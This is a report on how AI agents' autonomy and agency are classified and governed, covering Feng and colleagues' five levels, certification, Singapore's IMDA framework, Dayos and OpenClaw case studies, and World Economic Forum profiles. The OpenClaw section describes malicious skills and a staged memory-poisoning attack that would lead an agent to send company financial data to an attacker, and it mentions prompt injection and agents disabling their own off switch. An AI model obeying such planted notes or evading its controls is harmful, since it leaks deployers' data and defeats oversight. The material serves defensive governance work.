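At L4, the agent shows its plan only to inform the user. It chooses the datasets itself and contacts the user when it needs a password or approval for a consequential step. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. An L3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

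At L5, the agent produces the whole report, including code and figures, from the original request. The user can read a log of the agent's activity but can influence the work only by pressing an emergency off switch.

| Level | User's role | Controls the user must have | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Control of planning; the agent acts only when called or approved | Microsoft Copilot |
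| L2 | Collaborator | Ability to take over and hand back work; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Approval of consequential actions; a say in which actions need it | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research system |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to 30 prominent agents and found that most operate across several levels. ChatGPT Agent, for example, ranges from L2 to L4. Browser agents were mostly at L4 or L5. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents were at L1 or L2 while a person configured the agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by an event such as a new email. The team relied on public documents and did not test how the agents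 behaved. Feng also co-wrote the paper that proposed the scheme, so the index is not an independent check of it.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that capability does not determine autonomy, since the same model and tools can support all five versions of the research agent. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, narrow task. Increasing an agent's autonomy is therefore a decision for which the developer is responsible.

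They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on an agent's tools. Autonomy and agency can vary independently, as can autonomy and action space.

In their view, more autonomy does not make an agent better. They recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill, and L4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. L5 is harder to justify because small errors can compound when nobody can intervene. They think it may be justified in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

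Some companies give agents less autonomy than their abilities would allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates an agent's capability and its permitted autonomy on separate five-level scales. One system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, has level 4 capability but only level 3 permission. A person supervises it because an uncontrolled repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at level 3, but the company limits it to giving advice at level 2, partly because a wrong choice of equipment can't be reversed once the equipment is down a well.

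Zheng and colleagues object that the five user roles come with no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it a particular level of autonomy. This criticism is fair, because the roles are a clear list of options but a deployer needs other information to choose among them.

Autonomy also depends on capability more than the research example suggests. A developer can instruct an agent to consult its user, but the agent must recognize when it needs to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person about them. With all the information supplied, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When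 they had to work out what to ask, they solved only 5–39%. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

An agent designed for L3 could therefore act like an L5 agent when it should be asking a question. Training may help, since Trinh and colleagues taught a smaller model to ask better questions and it then completed more tasks. For now, developers fully control an agent's autonomy only where software forces it to stop, because a model that has to decide for itself may not stop when they intended.

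### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's level. The autonomy certificate, a digital document, would state the maximum level at which the agent can operate, given its environment and its technical specifications, including its model, prompts and tools. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company, would run its own private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

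A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool that can alter a database or moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Renewal means repeating the procedure, although the certifying body could handle minor updates more quickly.

Certificates could help testers decide what to focus on, such as long-term planning for an L5 agent or how an L3 agent decides when to ask the user for input. They could also help developers combine agents. A group of only L1 agents would wait indefinitely for instructions, while a group of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

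A certificate's maximum level would be less informative for a product with several modes. ChatGPT Agent, for example, would need an L4 certificate even for a customer who used it only at L2. The certificate would also limit an agent's autonomy but not the damage it could do. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an L4 agent that can earn its own revenue once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs no click. If the invoice agent's payment limit rose from $5,000 to $50,000, the certifying body might require a renewal, but the new certificate would show the same level.

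### How an assisted evaluation assigns a level

A certifying body would need a way to measure autonomy. Most tests measure how many tasks an agent completes alone. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which measures the least help an agent needs from a person or another AI agent to reach a pass threshold.

In the first round, the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches T is rated L5. If it falls short, the user gives L4 help in the next round, such as approving or rejecting actions. If it fails again, the user adds L3 help, such as advice and preferences, and continues down the levels until the agent passes. The evaluators confirm the level from a log of the user's actions. Rating an agent L1 takes five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

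Suppose that an agent attempts 50 research tasks and T is 90%. These invented results show how its level would depend on the model inside it:

| Round | User's help | Agent with older model | Same agent with newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 of 50 (62%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 39 of 50 (78%) | Not needed |
| 3 | Advice and preferences | 46 of 50 (92%) | Not needed |
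| Level | | L3 | L5 |

The newer model moves the agent from L3 to L5, although its developer has not changed when it should consult the user. The procedure has measured how well the agent works without help, which is the capability that Feng and colleagues wanted to separate from autonomy. The level also depends on the threshold T, which should not affect how much an agent was designed to involve its user. With T at 75%, the agent with the older model would be L4, and with T at 60% it would be L5.

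Software that makes the agent wait for an answer partly prevents mistaken L5 ratings, because the agent cannot finish the first round alone. But an agent that asks a question, gets no reply and carries on with a good guess can still be rated L5 by mistake. The logs do not help, because there is no user assistance to record.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an agent often makes mistakes and never asks for approval. It fails the first round, then passes when a user watches closely and rejects its bad actions. The evaluation would rate it L4, but once deployed it would act without asking anyone. A certificate is supposed to guarantee that an agent will involve its user at least as much as its level requires, but the evaluation can show that an agent needs help without showing that it will wait for that help.

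### Repairing the evaluation

Feng and colleagues aim to measure how much user involvement an agent requests, but their procedure falls short of this. Evaluators could measure it by making the user available from the first round and recording each request, whether the agent waited for the answer, and whether it accepted a refusal. They would then report autonomy and task success separately.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for sharing web tasks between a person and several agents, and one of its experiments shows why both results matter. The system completed 30.3% of 162 test tasks alone. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks and relied on the user for the final answer in 18%. Under the original procedure, this system would be L5 with a threshold of 30% but not with a threshold of 50%. The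 10% figure more directly describes how the system involves a user.

How often an agent asks is still not enough, because it may ask the wrong questions. Trinh and colleagues combine precision (P), the share of questions that address a real gap in the information, with recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would have a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, giving a score of 14.5%. This scoring method would suit a test of L3 agents, whose purpose is to consult, but would work badly for L4 agents, because a required request such as "May I pay this $7,000 invoice?" fills no gap in the information and would count as irrelevant.

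For an L4 agent, evaluators could instead list the points where it must stop and count how often it does. If a test of the invoice agent included 20 invoices over $5,000, the agent should stop 20 times. Paying even one without approval would be a failure, even if the invoice was genuine. A perfect result would still be weak evidence, since an agent that skipped 13% of its approvals would have about a 6% chance of passing. To show with 95% confidence that the agent skips fewer than 1% of its approvals, evaluators would need to test it on about 300 large invoices without a failure.

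Even an agent that always stops for approval may get little real supervision, because users may start to approve everything without thinking, as Feng and colleagues warn. Anthropic has since measured how people approve agents' actions in practice.

### Reading autonomy from code

An evaluator who can read the software may be able to tell whether it forces the agent to stop without running 300 trials. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose assessing agents from their code without running them. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

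They rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer has organized the agents' interactions, how the system involves a human, and whether people can see what it is doing. Some ratings come almost directly from a setting. AutoGen's setting for human involvement, for example, has three values: "always" makes the agent seek input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until a person ends the process, and "never" lets it run without waiting for anyone.

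Three researchers scored ten applications. Seven received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, and eight received it for actions. Overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.67 for the organization of interactions and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is surprising because an agent's tools are defined in its code, but Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can also add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes the code harder to review.

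Code inspection takes few resources and avoids the danger of running a harmful agent to find out what it does. But settings can be misleading, for example when an application contains one agent that talks to the user and several others that run code without asking anyone. The pilot also did not compare its ratings with how the ten applications behaved in use.

Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how an agent and its user interact. The objection holds for an L3 agent, whose questions depend on the model's judgement. It matters less for the invoice agent's payment limit, because a few lines of code that block large payments are better evidence than 20 successful trials. It is therefore best to use both methods, inspecting code for compulsory stops and running an assisted evaluation for voluntary ones. A certifying body would have to require access to the code, since 23 of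 the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are fully closed-source.

### A second scale for what the agent can do

Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy but define levels only for autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), written for regulated organizations such as public authorities, keeps their five autonomy levels and adds five for agency. Safin and Balta define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, which covers the actions it can take and the information it can reach.

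| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only with the material it receives | Summarizing a supplied document |
| 2 | Use safe local tools | Checking a form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read external sources but not change them | Searching a case-law database |
| 4 | Make external changes that are cheap to undo | Creating a draft case note |
| 5 | Make external changes that are costly to undo | Submitting a final filing or a payment |

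They argue that reversibility belongs on this second scale because it depends on the action and how hard it is to undo, not on who authorized it. A clerk's approval makes a wrong payment less likely but no easier to recover. ExxonMobil's scheme mixes the two, because at its third level of permitted autonomy an action needs human approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard.

Safin and Balta treat agency and autonomy as separate but linked scales. People correct fewer errors as autonomy rises, so an organization has to limit an agent's agency to what the agent can do reliably alone. They consider two combinations practical even under strict rules: a powerful agent that a person directs step by step, and an independent agent that can only read. An agent with high agency and high autonomy offers the most benefit and is the hardest to justify. They present this trade-off as a sketch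 and have not measured it.

Designers can adjust an agent's autonomy or its agency. Requiring a person's approval at fixed points lowers autonomy, as does "escalation", where the agent hands a case to a person when it is unsure. Passing work to another agent instead of a person raises autonomy. Removing a tool or restricting what it accepts lowers agency, as does "write staging", where the agent creates a draft that takes effect only after a separate step.

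In one worked example, a public-sector organization uses an agent to classify incoming documents and email each one to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but decided against it once the classifier was accurate enough. The agent now works at autonomy L5 when its confidence is high and at L4 otherwise, when it refers the document to an expert.

They put the emails at agency level 4, partly because the recipients can catch mistakes, but that seems too lenient. A department that receives a document by mistake can forward it, but its staff may already have read it, which would rule out exact restoration under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. If the documents contain sensitive personal data, level 5 would be safer.

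### The invoice agent on both scales

The invoice agent's autonomy is L4, because the company decides in advance which payments need approval and the clerk is otherwise not involved. Its agency is level 5, because it can make payments. The levels of its individual actions are more varied:

| Action | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | L5 | 3 |
| Writing a draft ledger entry | L5 | 4 |
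| Paying $1,200 | L5 | 5 |
| Paying $7,000 | L4 | 5 |

The $1,200 payment is at the highest level on each scale, the combination Safin and Balta consider hardest to justify. The agent's overall autonomy rating of L4 obscures this because it is based on an approval step that most invoices may never reach. A deployer should therefore classify an agent's actions as well as the agent itself.

It is less clear who the agent's user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but the invoice agent starts work when a supplier's email arrives. Taken literally, their definition could make the supplier the user, or even someone who sends a forged invoice. It is more sensible to treat the company as the user, because it gave the agent a standing instruction to process its bills, and to treat the clerk as acting on the company's behalf.

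L4 also does not correspond to level 4 on other scales. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the invoice agent's autonomy is A.3, which Staufer and colleagues treat as equivalent to Feng's L2. A company comparing agents rated under different schemes needs to check how each scheme defines its levels, because going by the numbers alone could put it off by two levels.

Write staging would reduce the agent's agency by having it add payments to a batch that the bank processes later, instead of paying suppliers directly. Each payment would be at agency level 4 while it waited, because anyone with access could delete it at no cost. If a clerk had to release the batch, every payment would need a person's approval, and the company would lose some of the time the agent saves. If the bank released it automatically each evening, the agent would keep its autonomy on small payments, but staff would have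 only until then to notice a forged invoice.

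## Singapore's government framework: scope of action, reversibility and autonomy

After rating an agent's powers and independence, a deployer still has to decide whether to use it and under what limits. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is a guide to that decision. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June with a case study from the drug maker MSD.

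The framework is voluntary. Organizations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, as Chan points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, written for the law firm Bird & Bird.

IMDA's advice has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people accountable, use technical controls, and prepare the agent's users. The classification belongs to the first part, but its results affect the other three.

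### A grid of action space and autonomy

IMDA plots an agent's action space against its autonomy. The action space grows as the agent's tools reach beyond a sealed test area to the company's own systems and then to outside ones. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on human involvement. IMDA condenses the five user roles of Feng and colleagues into four kinds of involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes.

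A software-engineering agent illustrates the four corners of the grid:

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the files in a directory but needs approval to read one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features without asking |

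The grid is useful when a team wants to expand what an agent does. Suppose the agent that diagnoses faults works well and the team wants it to fix them too. Giving it write access and removing a person from the process are separate decisions, so the team can grant write access and still require a person to approve each change.

One corner combines two different safeguards. An agent with a large action space counts as less autonomous if a person approves each step or if it follows a fixed procedure. An agent that followed a fixed procedure all night with nobody watching would therefore count as less autonomous, although Feng and colleagues would place its user at the observer end of their scale. The procedure makes the agent's behavior more predictable, but nobody is there to notice when it is wrong for the case.

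### Factors that affect impact and likelihood

The grid omits reversibility and the kind of work an agent does. IMDA includes both in a longer list of factors, which it divides between impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood. It describes the list as incomplete. Version 1.5 added the last two factors in the table.

| Factor | Affects | Example of higher risk | Example of lower risk |
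|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Carrying out financial transactions | Summarizing internal meetings |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Using customers' personal data | Using only public information |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Sending data to other companies' software | Using only internal or sealed-off tools |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Writing to a database, or operating any screen | Reading a database, or choosing from a few set tools |
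| Reversibility | Impact | Emailing people outside the company | Scheduling a meeting |
| Level of autonomy | Likelihood | Choosing every step by its own judgement | Following a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy | Extracting action points from a transcript |
| Access to external systems | Likelihood | Reading the open web | Reading material that trusted staff maintain |
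| Outside provider or operator | Likelihood | A vendor's agent that the company can barely inspect | An agent the company built and can fully inspect |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents that hand work to one another | One agent working through steps in order |

Access to external systems appears twice because information can travel in both directions. An agent that sends information out can leak data to another company or overwhelm that company's systems with requests, which makes an error more harmful. Prompt injection becomes more likely when the agent reads text that strangers wrote. An agent that sends a nightly report to an outside auditor has mainly the first problem, one that reads a daily file of news articles has mainly the second, and the invoice agent has both. Counting the factor twice is therefore reasonable, because if an outside connection doubled both the probability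 and the severity of a harm, the expected loss would be four times as large.

Other factors could also have been listed under both likelihood and impact. IMDA lists system complexity under likelihood but adds that interacting components can compound any negative effects, which affects impact. Autonomy, also listed under likelihood, can affect impact too, because an unsupervised agent can repeat an error many times before anyone checks.

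The separate factor for sensitive data improves on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, where an agent that can only read might score zero. The property company City Developments Limited identified data leakage as a key risk of its internal agent, which retrieves business information for staff. According to IMDA, the consultancy Knovel tested for leaks using seven user accounts with access to different parts of the business. From a restricted account, the testers asked increasingly indirect questions about information closed to that user, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those an authorized user received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of hidden information to see whether it would complete them.

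To analyse possible attacks, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. For the invoice agent, the path would start with a supplier's email and run through the model to the ledger, the stored notes and the payment request. If the model is the only safeguard on any route from the email to the bank, that route needs another control.

### From the assessment to permissions and checkpoints

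Companies first need to decide whether to use an agent at all. IMDA advises them to weigh a use case's risks against its benefits, and notes that a fixed workflow may suit some cases better. For example, a company whose invoices almost always match a single order would gain little from an agent's flexibility but would still take on its risks.

If an agent seems suitable, the company next decides which tools and data it may use. The general rule is least privilege, meaning the agent gets only what the task requires. A coding assistant that already has current software documentation, for example, may not need to search the web. Employees should not be able to give an agent access that they lack themselves, and each agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written in the agent's instructions, and recommends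 closer monitoring or human review where only written limits are available.

Companies have applied this advice in different ways. At Bank of Singapore, agents read tax and property documents and draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from. They can't start work on their own or decide anything about the customer, so the main limit is on autonomy. MSD instead sorts agents into five levels of agency and reviews the higher levels more heavily. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest levels need an architecture review and software that enforces policy while the agent runs. By default, MSD also confines agents built into other companies' products to those products, because the vendors may not have thoroughly tested actions that cross into other systems.

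The third decision is where a person must approve an action. IMDA suggests checkpoints for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision;
- irreversible actions, among which it lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments;
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

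To keep reviewers attentive, requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason. IMDA also recommends measuring how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate may indicate automation bias. It may equally mean the agent is usually right. A company could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a request that the reviewer should reject.

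Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how a company can reduce approval requests. It reads files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a type of command can last indefinitely within a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but contains something suspicious, such as an extra instruction to write an unexpected file, the software can prompt the user again. This check is necessary because the person who gave the lasting approval had not seen the later command.

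Companies then test whether the limits work. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. Its four-step procedure begins with identifying risks and designing tests, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. The kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made, according to Chee (2026), *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. Some risk remains after all controls are in place, and IMDA leaves the company to judge whether that risk is tolerable.

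### How Dayos sorted its support tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, provides the most complete example of a classification that determines permissions. It replaced its ServiceNow system for IT support requests with an agent built on its product Hero. The agent reads every internal ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or sends it to a person.

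Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can someone undo the action? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? IMDA gives the resulting tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Assessment | Types of ticket | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
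| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Check logs, find the probable cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

For Tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos may later allow some automation in Tier 3 if safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection prove effective.

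The tiers connect risk to permission more directly than a single rating for the whole agent would. A rating based on the most dangerous ticket would have prevented the agent from handling status inquiries, and one based on the average ticket might have let it change security settings.

Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. That figure is the cost of the old licences and excludes the new agent's running costs and the time engineers spend on approvals and audits. Dayos also sells the product, and in a May press release about the framework it advertised the entry-level version at $60,000 a year (Dayos, 2026). A customer paying that price and giving up identical licences would save $61,000 a year before other costs.

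The company's automation figures are also inconsistent. According to the framework, Tier 1 makes up 60% of tickets and is fully automated. In a June press release, Dayos (2026) reported that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously. If both 60% figures are accurate, the agent resolves 36% of all tickets without an engineer (0.6 × 0.6), rather than 60%. The June figure may be a careless summary of the tier's size.

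### Are password resets fully reversible?

Dayos argues that engineers can be left out of Tier 1 because every action in it is reversible, so "errors can be corrected without any lasting damage". For a password reset, this is true only if the right person asked for it.

Suppose an impostor writes to the agent posing as a locked-out finance manager. The agent proposes a password reset and the impostor confirms it. The confirmation step would catch a misunderstanding with a genuine employee, but it gives no protection when the user is the attacker. The impostor then spends an hour reading salaries and supplier contracts. When the real manager complains, Dayos can reset the password again within a minute, which restores control of the account but doesn't undo the disclosure. By Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, the action stopped being reversible when an outsider saw the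 data. The audit might not examine that ticket, and could come two weeks too late if it did.

This risk is a reason to score a reset by whose account it opens, not to abolish automated resets, since impostors also fool human support staff. A reset for someone who can only book meeting rooms may well belong in Tier 1. A reset for a payroll administrator has a more severe worst case and should require either an engineer's approval or proof of identity through a separate channel, such as a device the company has already registered.

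"Access requests" are harder to defend as a Tier 1 category. Granting one usually means changing someone's permissions, and Dayos puts permission changes in Tier 3. There may be a sensible boundary, for instance between joining a shared calendar and becoming an administrator, but the agent itself sorts the tickets, so a request with misleading wording could be treated more leniently than it should be. Dayos says access controls on Hero's tools block unauthorized actions whatever the model decides. These controls would contain a sorting error if the tool for routine requests were technically unable to grant sensitive permissions.

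### OpenClaw, an agent with access to everything

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant first released in November 2025. Unlike Dayos's agent, which has a limited set of jobs, OpenClaw has almost no limits by default on the jobs it can do. People give it instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can write reports, answer customers, manage calendars or run code.

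Unless the user turns on a sealed environment, OpenClaw has all the privileges of the account that installed it, so it can read any file the user can read, including the passwords and access keys it stores for other services. In a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from anyone present. Default settings, rather than anyone's assessment, would start it in the grid's corner for a larger action space and more autonomy.

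Several of the framework's other factors also count against OpenClaw. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to it, including more than 100 of high severity and more than 10 critical ones. Users can download "skills", files that teach the agent new tasks, and by mid-February researchers had found 824 malicious ones in its public marketplace. Attackers could also exploit the agent's memory in stages. They might first plant a note telling it to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports, and later another telling it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks like ordinary office advice, but together they would send the company's financial data to the attacker the next time someone asked for a report.

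IMDA recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine, with its own accounts and access only to the files it needs. It advises against using the open-source version in systems that handle sensitive data, and against letting it complete financial transactions without human review. A separate system should control the off switch, the logs and the limits on outgoing traffic, because an agent that can disable its own off switch is not contained. Testers should ask for forbidden actions. If they tell the agent to "clean up the folder", for example, it should stop and show what it intends to delete. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) repeats much of this advice and includes a shorter list for individuals.

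These restrictions make OpenClaw less useful, since people like it because it can reach everything. IMDA accepts that users must trade safety against helpfulness, and asks that broad access be "an intentional decision" instead of a setting that someone overlooked. It also advises replacing one all-powerful agent with several narrow ones. Each agent then has a smaller action space, but if the agents pass work to one another, the system becomes more complex, which the framework counts as a source of risk. Separate calendar and coding agents that never communicate would avoid this problem.

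### No weights and no measure of benefits

The framework calls for deployers to weigh risks against benefits but gives no method for doing so. It assigns no weights to its factors and sets no threshold for how many unfavorable answers make an agent too risky. Two assessors could agree on every factor for the invoice agent and still reach different conclusions. One might treat irreversibility as decisive and require approval for every payment, while the other might cite the small sums and simple task and keep the $5,000 limit.

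IMDA gives benefits even less attention. It provides detailed examples for ten risk-related entries but doesn't list benefits or offer a method for measuring them. The case studies don't make up for this, because companies wrote about their own deployments and chose what to report. For instance, the security company Cyber Sierra used a system that answers compliance questionnaires to cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but the case study doesn't give the error rate for the answers or the time people spent checking them.

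Avoiding fixed weights makes sense because the framework has to serve a bank, a drug maker and a government agency, and an irreversible email matters far more to some of them than to others. Most of the factors are also judgements of degree, so multiplying them by official weights would produce numbers that look precise but have no basis. A voluntary guide can also change quickly. IMDA added risk factors and more than a dozen case studies within four months of the launch.

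The government has used similar arguments to defend keeping the framework voluntary. When Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked in May what would lead to enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, MDDI (2026) replied that uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving. When another member asked about high-risk AI in July, MDDI (2026) added that existing laws already cover many harms, such as unfair hiring and scams, and that sector guidelines give regulators useful feedback before they write rules. A third member asked in August whether requirements would become mandatory for high-consequence uses, and MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

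None of these replies specifies a threshold at which voluntary guidance would stop being enough. That may be changing, as CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses by October. Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that existing guidelines continue to apply to agents for now.

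The need for flexibility is a better reason for omitting fixed weights than for omitting a method of weighing benefits against risks. IMDA could advise companies to record a task's cost, duration and error rate before an agent takes it over, and to write down in advance what result would make them withdraw the agent. These steps would not require a national formula, and they would make it harder for a company to decide to use an agent first and assess the risks afterwards.

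### Classifying the invoice agent

The invoice agent belongs towards the corner of the grid with more autonomy and a larger action space, though not at its extreme. It can write to the ledger and move money through an outside bank, but it has four fixed tools and cannot operate a whole computer. Its level of human involvement is "agent operates, human approves". IMDA's example of this arrangement is an agent that needs approval for payments above a set amount.

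Most of the impact factors point to high risk. Payments leave little room for error, the agent handles confidential prices and bank details, and a completed payment may be hard to recover. The $5,000 limit reduces the harm from any one payment. The likelihood factors are more mixed. Matching an invoice to an order is a simple task for a single agent, but the agent reads email from strangers and pays most bills without asking for approval. High impact with moderate likelihood is a fair summary, although the framework has no rule for combining the two.

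It is unclear whether the framework permits the unapproved $1,200 payment. The arrangement just described allows it, but IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which it suggests human approval. In May, MDDI also told parliament that organizations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen "without human review". A strict reading would reduce the agent's limit from $5,000 to zero.

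The framework describes a payroll agent that takes a middle course, in which a person approves each monthly run but not each payment. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director authorizes the run in advance and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside that authority, and the agent never receives the salaries or bank account numbers. Payroll is easier to cap than invoices because a company knows roughly what its salaries will total, whereas its bills vary. An invoice cap would need more slack, and a forged bill could fit under it.

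Dayos's three questions suggest different permissions for the agent's different actions:

| Action | Likely assessment | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an order or drafting a ledger entry | Low severity, easy to undo | Automatic, with regular audits |
| Paying a known supplier's usual account | Moderate severity, partly recoverable | Automatic within a daily total that a clerk sets |
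| Paying a new account or an unusual amount | High severity, hard to recover | A clerk approves each payment |
| Changing a supplier's stored bank details | High severity, affects every later payment | None |

A cap on the daily total would stop the agent from making fifty payments of $4,900 in a day. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should enforce the cap and compare account numbers, because a forged invoice could cause the model to mistake a new account for the usual one.

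Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority, may eventually supply part of this control. It is working with banks and AI companies on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The check would stop an impostor's agent, or a genuine one that exceeded its limit, but the invoice agent could still pay a forged bill for $1,200 because its identity would be genuine and it would have permission to pay.

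## The World Economic Forum's authorization record for each deployment

Singapore's framework lists the factors a company should consider before it deploys an agent. The World Economic Forum has proposed a standard document for recording what the company decides. It developed the idea in two reports written with the consultancy Capgemini. The first, *AI Agents in Action* (2025), sets out a way to classify agents. The second, a 2026 playbook with the same main title, introduces the document, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which records what an agent may do in one workflow.

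### A robot vacuum cleaner and a personal assistant

The 2025 classification starts with a plain description of the agent's function and use case. It then places the agent on five scales:

- **Role** runs from specialist to generalist.
- **Predictability** depends on whether the same input always produces the same output.
- **Autonomy** is how far the agent decides when and how to act towards a goal.
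- **Authority** is what its permissions allow, from read-only access to full administrative control.
- **Environment** runs from simple and static to complex and uncertain. Together with the use case, it makes up the agent's operating context.

A robot vacuum cleaner is a specialist. Its autonomy is medium because it finds its own way around a home it has mapped, but its authority is low because it can only sense, move and vacuum. The Forum rates it as deterministic and its environment as moderate, since obstacles sometimes move. A personal assistant is a generalist that works across email, calendars and office software. Its authority grows if its user lets it send messages instead of only drafting them. Larsen concludes in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* that the assistant needs much more scrutiny than the vacuum.

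Authority here is close to the permissions part of an agent's action space. This similarity supports rating authority separately from autonomy, as Safin and Balta rate agency separately from autonomy.

The predictability scale is less useful because agents built on language models can rarely guarantee identical outputs, so most of the agents the Forum is concerned with would get the same rating. The playbook has no scale for reversibility, although it later makes reversibility part of the record. The scales also have no defined levels, so each assessor has to decide what "medium" autonomy means.

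### Whether a task needs an agent

Before a company writes an ACAP, the World Economic Forum asks it to check that an agent is the right tool. By the main test, an agent is probably suitable if the company can describe the goal and the constraints but not every step. Other signs are that earlier findings change what should happen next, or that the system must choose among tools as it works. If the steps are fixed in advance, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain.

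The invoice agent passes because it has a clear goal, paying a supplier the right amount for goods received, and its steps vary when one invoice covers parts of two orders. But a task could also pass because nobody has tried to write down its steps. A company should first write out a fixed workflow, then count how many of last year's invoices that workflow would have failed to handle.

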